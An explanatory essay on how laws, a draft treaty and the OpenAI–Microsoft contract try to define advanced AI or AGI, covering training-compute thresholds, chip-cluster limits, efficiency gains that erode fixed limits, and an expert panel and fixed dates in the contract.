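Machines and buildings are much easier to regulate than intelligence. In March 2026, a draft bill from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders (2026) cited the Statement on Superintelligence among its reasons for halting the construction of AI data centres. The bill could define a data centre by its buildings, equipment and server racks, without specifying how intelligent the software inside had to be.

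Training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, is a more precise stand-in. Hawley and Blumenthal's bill defines superintelligence, but it also defines an "advanced artificial intelligence system" as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. This threshold identifies systems expensive enough to be worth the government's attention, whether or not they are superhuman.

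In November 2025, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, published a draft treaty with a much lower limit. It would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ operations and require monitoring of those that use between 10²² and 10²⁴. It would also put any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 processors in a monitored facility.

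A developer can calculate compute before training begins. For many language models, a good approximation is

C = 6 × N × D

where N is the number of adjustable values in the model and D is the number of tokens, or pieces of text, that it processes in training. A model with one trillion values and 15 trillion tokens needs 9 × 10²⁵ operations, which is just below the Senate bill's threshold. With 20 trillion tokens it needs 1.2 × 10²⁶ and is above it. Both sides of a dispute can do this multiplication, and neither has to wait to see what the model can do.

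An inspector can also estimate the total from the hardware. Suppose an H100 performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second in training. Reaching 10²⁶ operations in 100 days would take about 29,000 H100s, which are hard to hide, but reaching 10²⁴ would take only about 290. This is why MIRI's draft needs the rule about small groups of chips. A group of 16 H100s would take about five years to reach 10²⁴ operations, and a smaller group would take longer.

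Even this measure needs some definitions. If a company uses an old model to write training material for a new one, honest parties could disagree about whether to count the old model's operations. If writing the material takes 6 × 10²⁵ operations and training takes the same number, the new model is above 10²⁶ only if both are counted. A drafter can fix this problem with one more sentence, but nobody has managed to do that for "most domains".

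### What a compute limit misses

Compute measures the effort that goes into a system, and researchers keep finding ways to get more ability from the same effort. If the compute needed for a given ability halves every h years, a system that needs C operations today will fit under a limit of L after

t = h × log₂(C/L) years

Suppose a dangerous system would take 10²⁷ operations with today's methods, and that requirement halves every year. The system would fit under a limit of 10²⁶ in about 3.3 years and under MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ in about ten. If the requirement halved every six months, those times would also halve. A fixed limit would therefore only delay such a system, and its developer could eventually build it while clearly obeying the rule.

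The drafters knew that more efficient training could make their definitions outdated. Under the U.S. Congress bill, the Secretary of Energy can propose a new definition of an advanced system, but it takes effect only if Congress approves it by joint resolution. This protects developers from a sudden change of rules, though training could improve again before Congress acts. MIRI's draft would also restrict research that makes training more efficient. That addresses the cause directly, but it brings back a problem of definition, because an inspector would have to decide which mathematical ideas counted as AI research.

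A training limit also doesn't account for what people do with a model after training. GPT-6 Astra scored far higher on the ARC-AGI-3 puzzles with different software around it, and counting training operations would not have revealed the difference. Running a thousand copies of a model, or letting one copy think for a week, also adds nothing to the training total.

The limit can also apply to harmless systems. A model trained only to predict the weather might use more than 10²⁴ operations and be useless for anything else. MIRI's researchers presumably accept this because they believe superintelligence would probably kill everyone. Someone who considers that unlikely will object to banning a useful weather model just for being similar in size to a dangerous system.

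### A price, a panel and a date

Microsoft and OpenAI needed a definition of AGI to set the limits of their contract. Microsoft had invested billions of dollars in OpenAI in exchange for a share of its revenue and the right to use its technology, but those rights didn't extend to AGI. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...", and under the early agreement OpenAI's board would decide when the company had achieved it.

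This meant that OpenAI could gain by announcing AGI early, and Microsoft by insisting that it hadn't arrived. The charter's definition couldn't settle the argument, since it doesn't specify which humans the systems must outperform, by how much, or how to count "most" work.

In December 2024, The Information reported that OpenAI and Microsoft had privately agreed in 2023 that OpenAI would have AGI when its systems could generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion in total. Because the reported wording concerned profits the systems could generate, rather than past profits that accountants can add up, OpenAI might have claimed to have AGI based on a forecast, and Microsoft could have disputed the claim with a lower forecast.

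Profit is also a poor measure of ability. A chatbot that made $20 a year in profit from each of a billion users would reach $100 billion in five years, even if it outperformed no one at their job. A system that found a cure for a disease might make no profit if the cure were given away.

In October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft announced new terms. OpenAI could still declare that it had reached AGI, but an independent panel of experts would have to verify it. Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, even after AGI. OpenAI would keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue until the panel confirmed AGI. Microsoft's rights to confidential research methods would last until that confirmation or until 2030, whichever came first.

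A panel solves part of the problem, because both companies can agree that it has voted even if one of them dislikes the result. But it doesn't help them predict the vote. The announcement gave no test for the panel to apply, so two equally honest panels might reach different conclusions about the same system. If OpenAI were paying Microsoft $4 billion a year, an extra six months of deliberation would also cost OpenAI $2 billion. And a panel can verify AGI only once there is a system to examine, which is acceptable for dividing revenue but would be far too late for a ban.

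In April 2026, OpenAI and Microsoft changed the terms again. OpenAI's payments now continue until 2030 regardless of its technological progress, up to a fixed total, and Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models and products runs until 2032 but is no longer exclusive. The companies thus replaced a condition they might have fought over in court with dates that neither can dispute. This doesn't prove that they had given up on defining AGI, because they had other reasons to renegotiate, including OpenAI's wish to sell its models through Microsoft's competitors.
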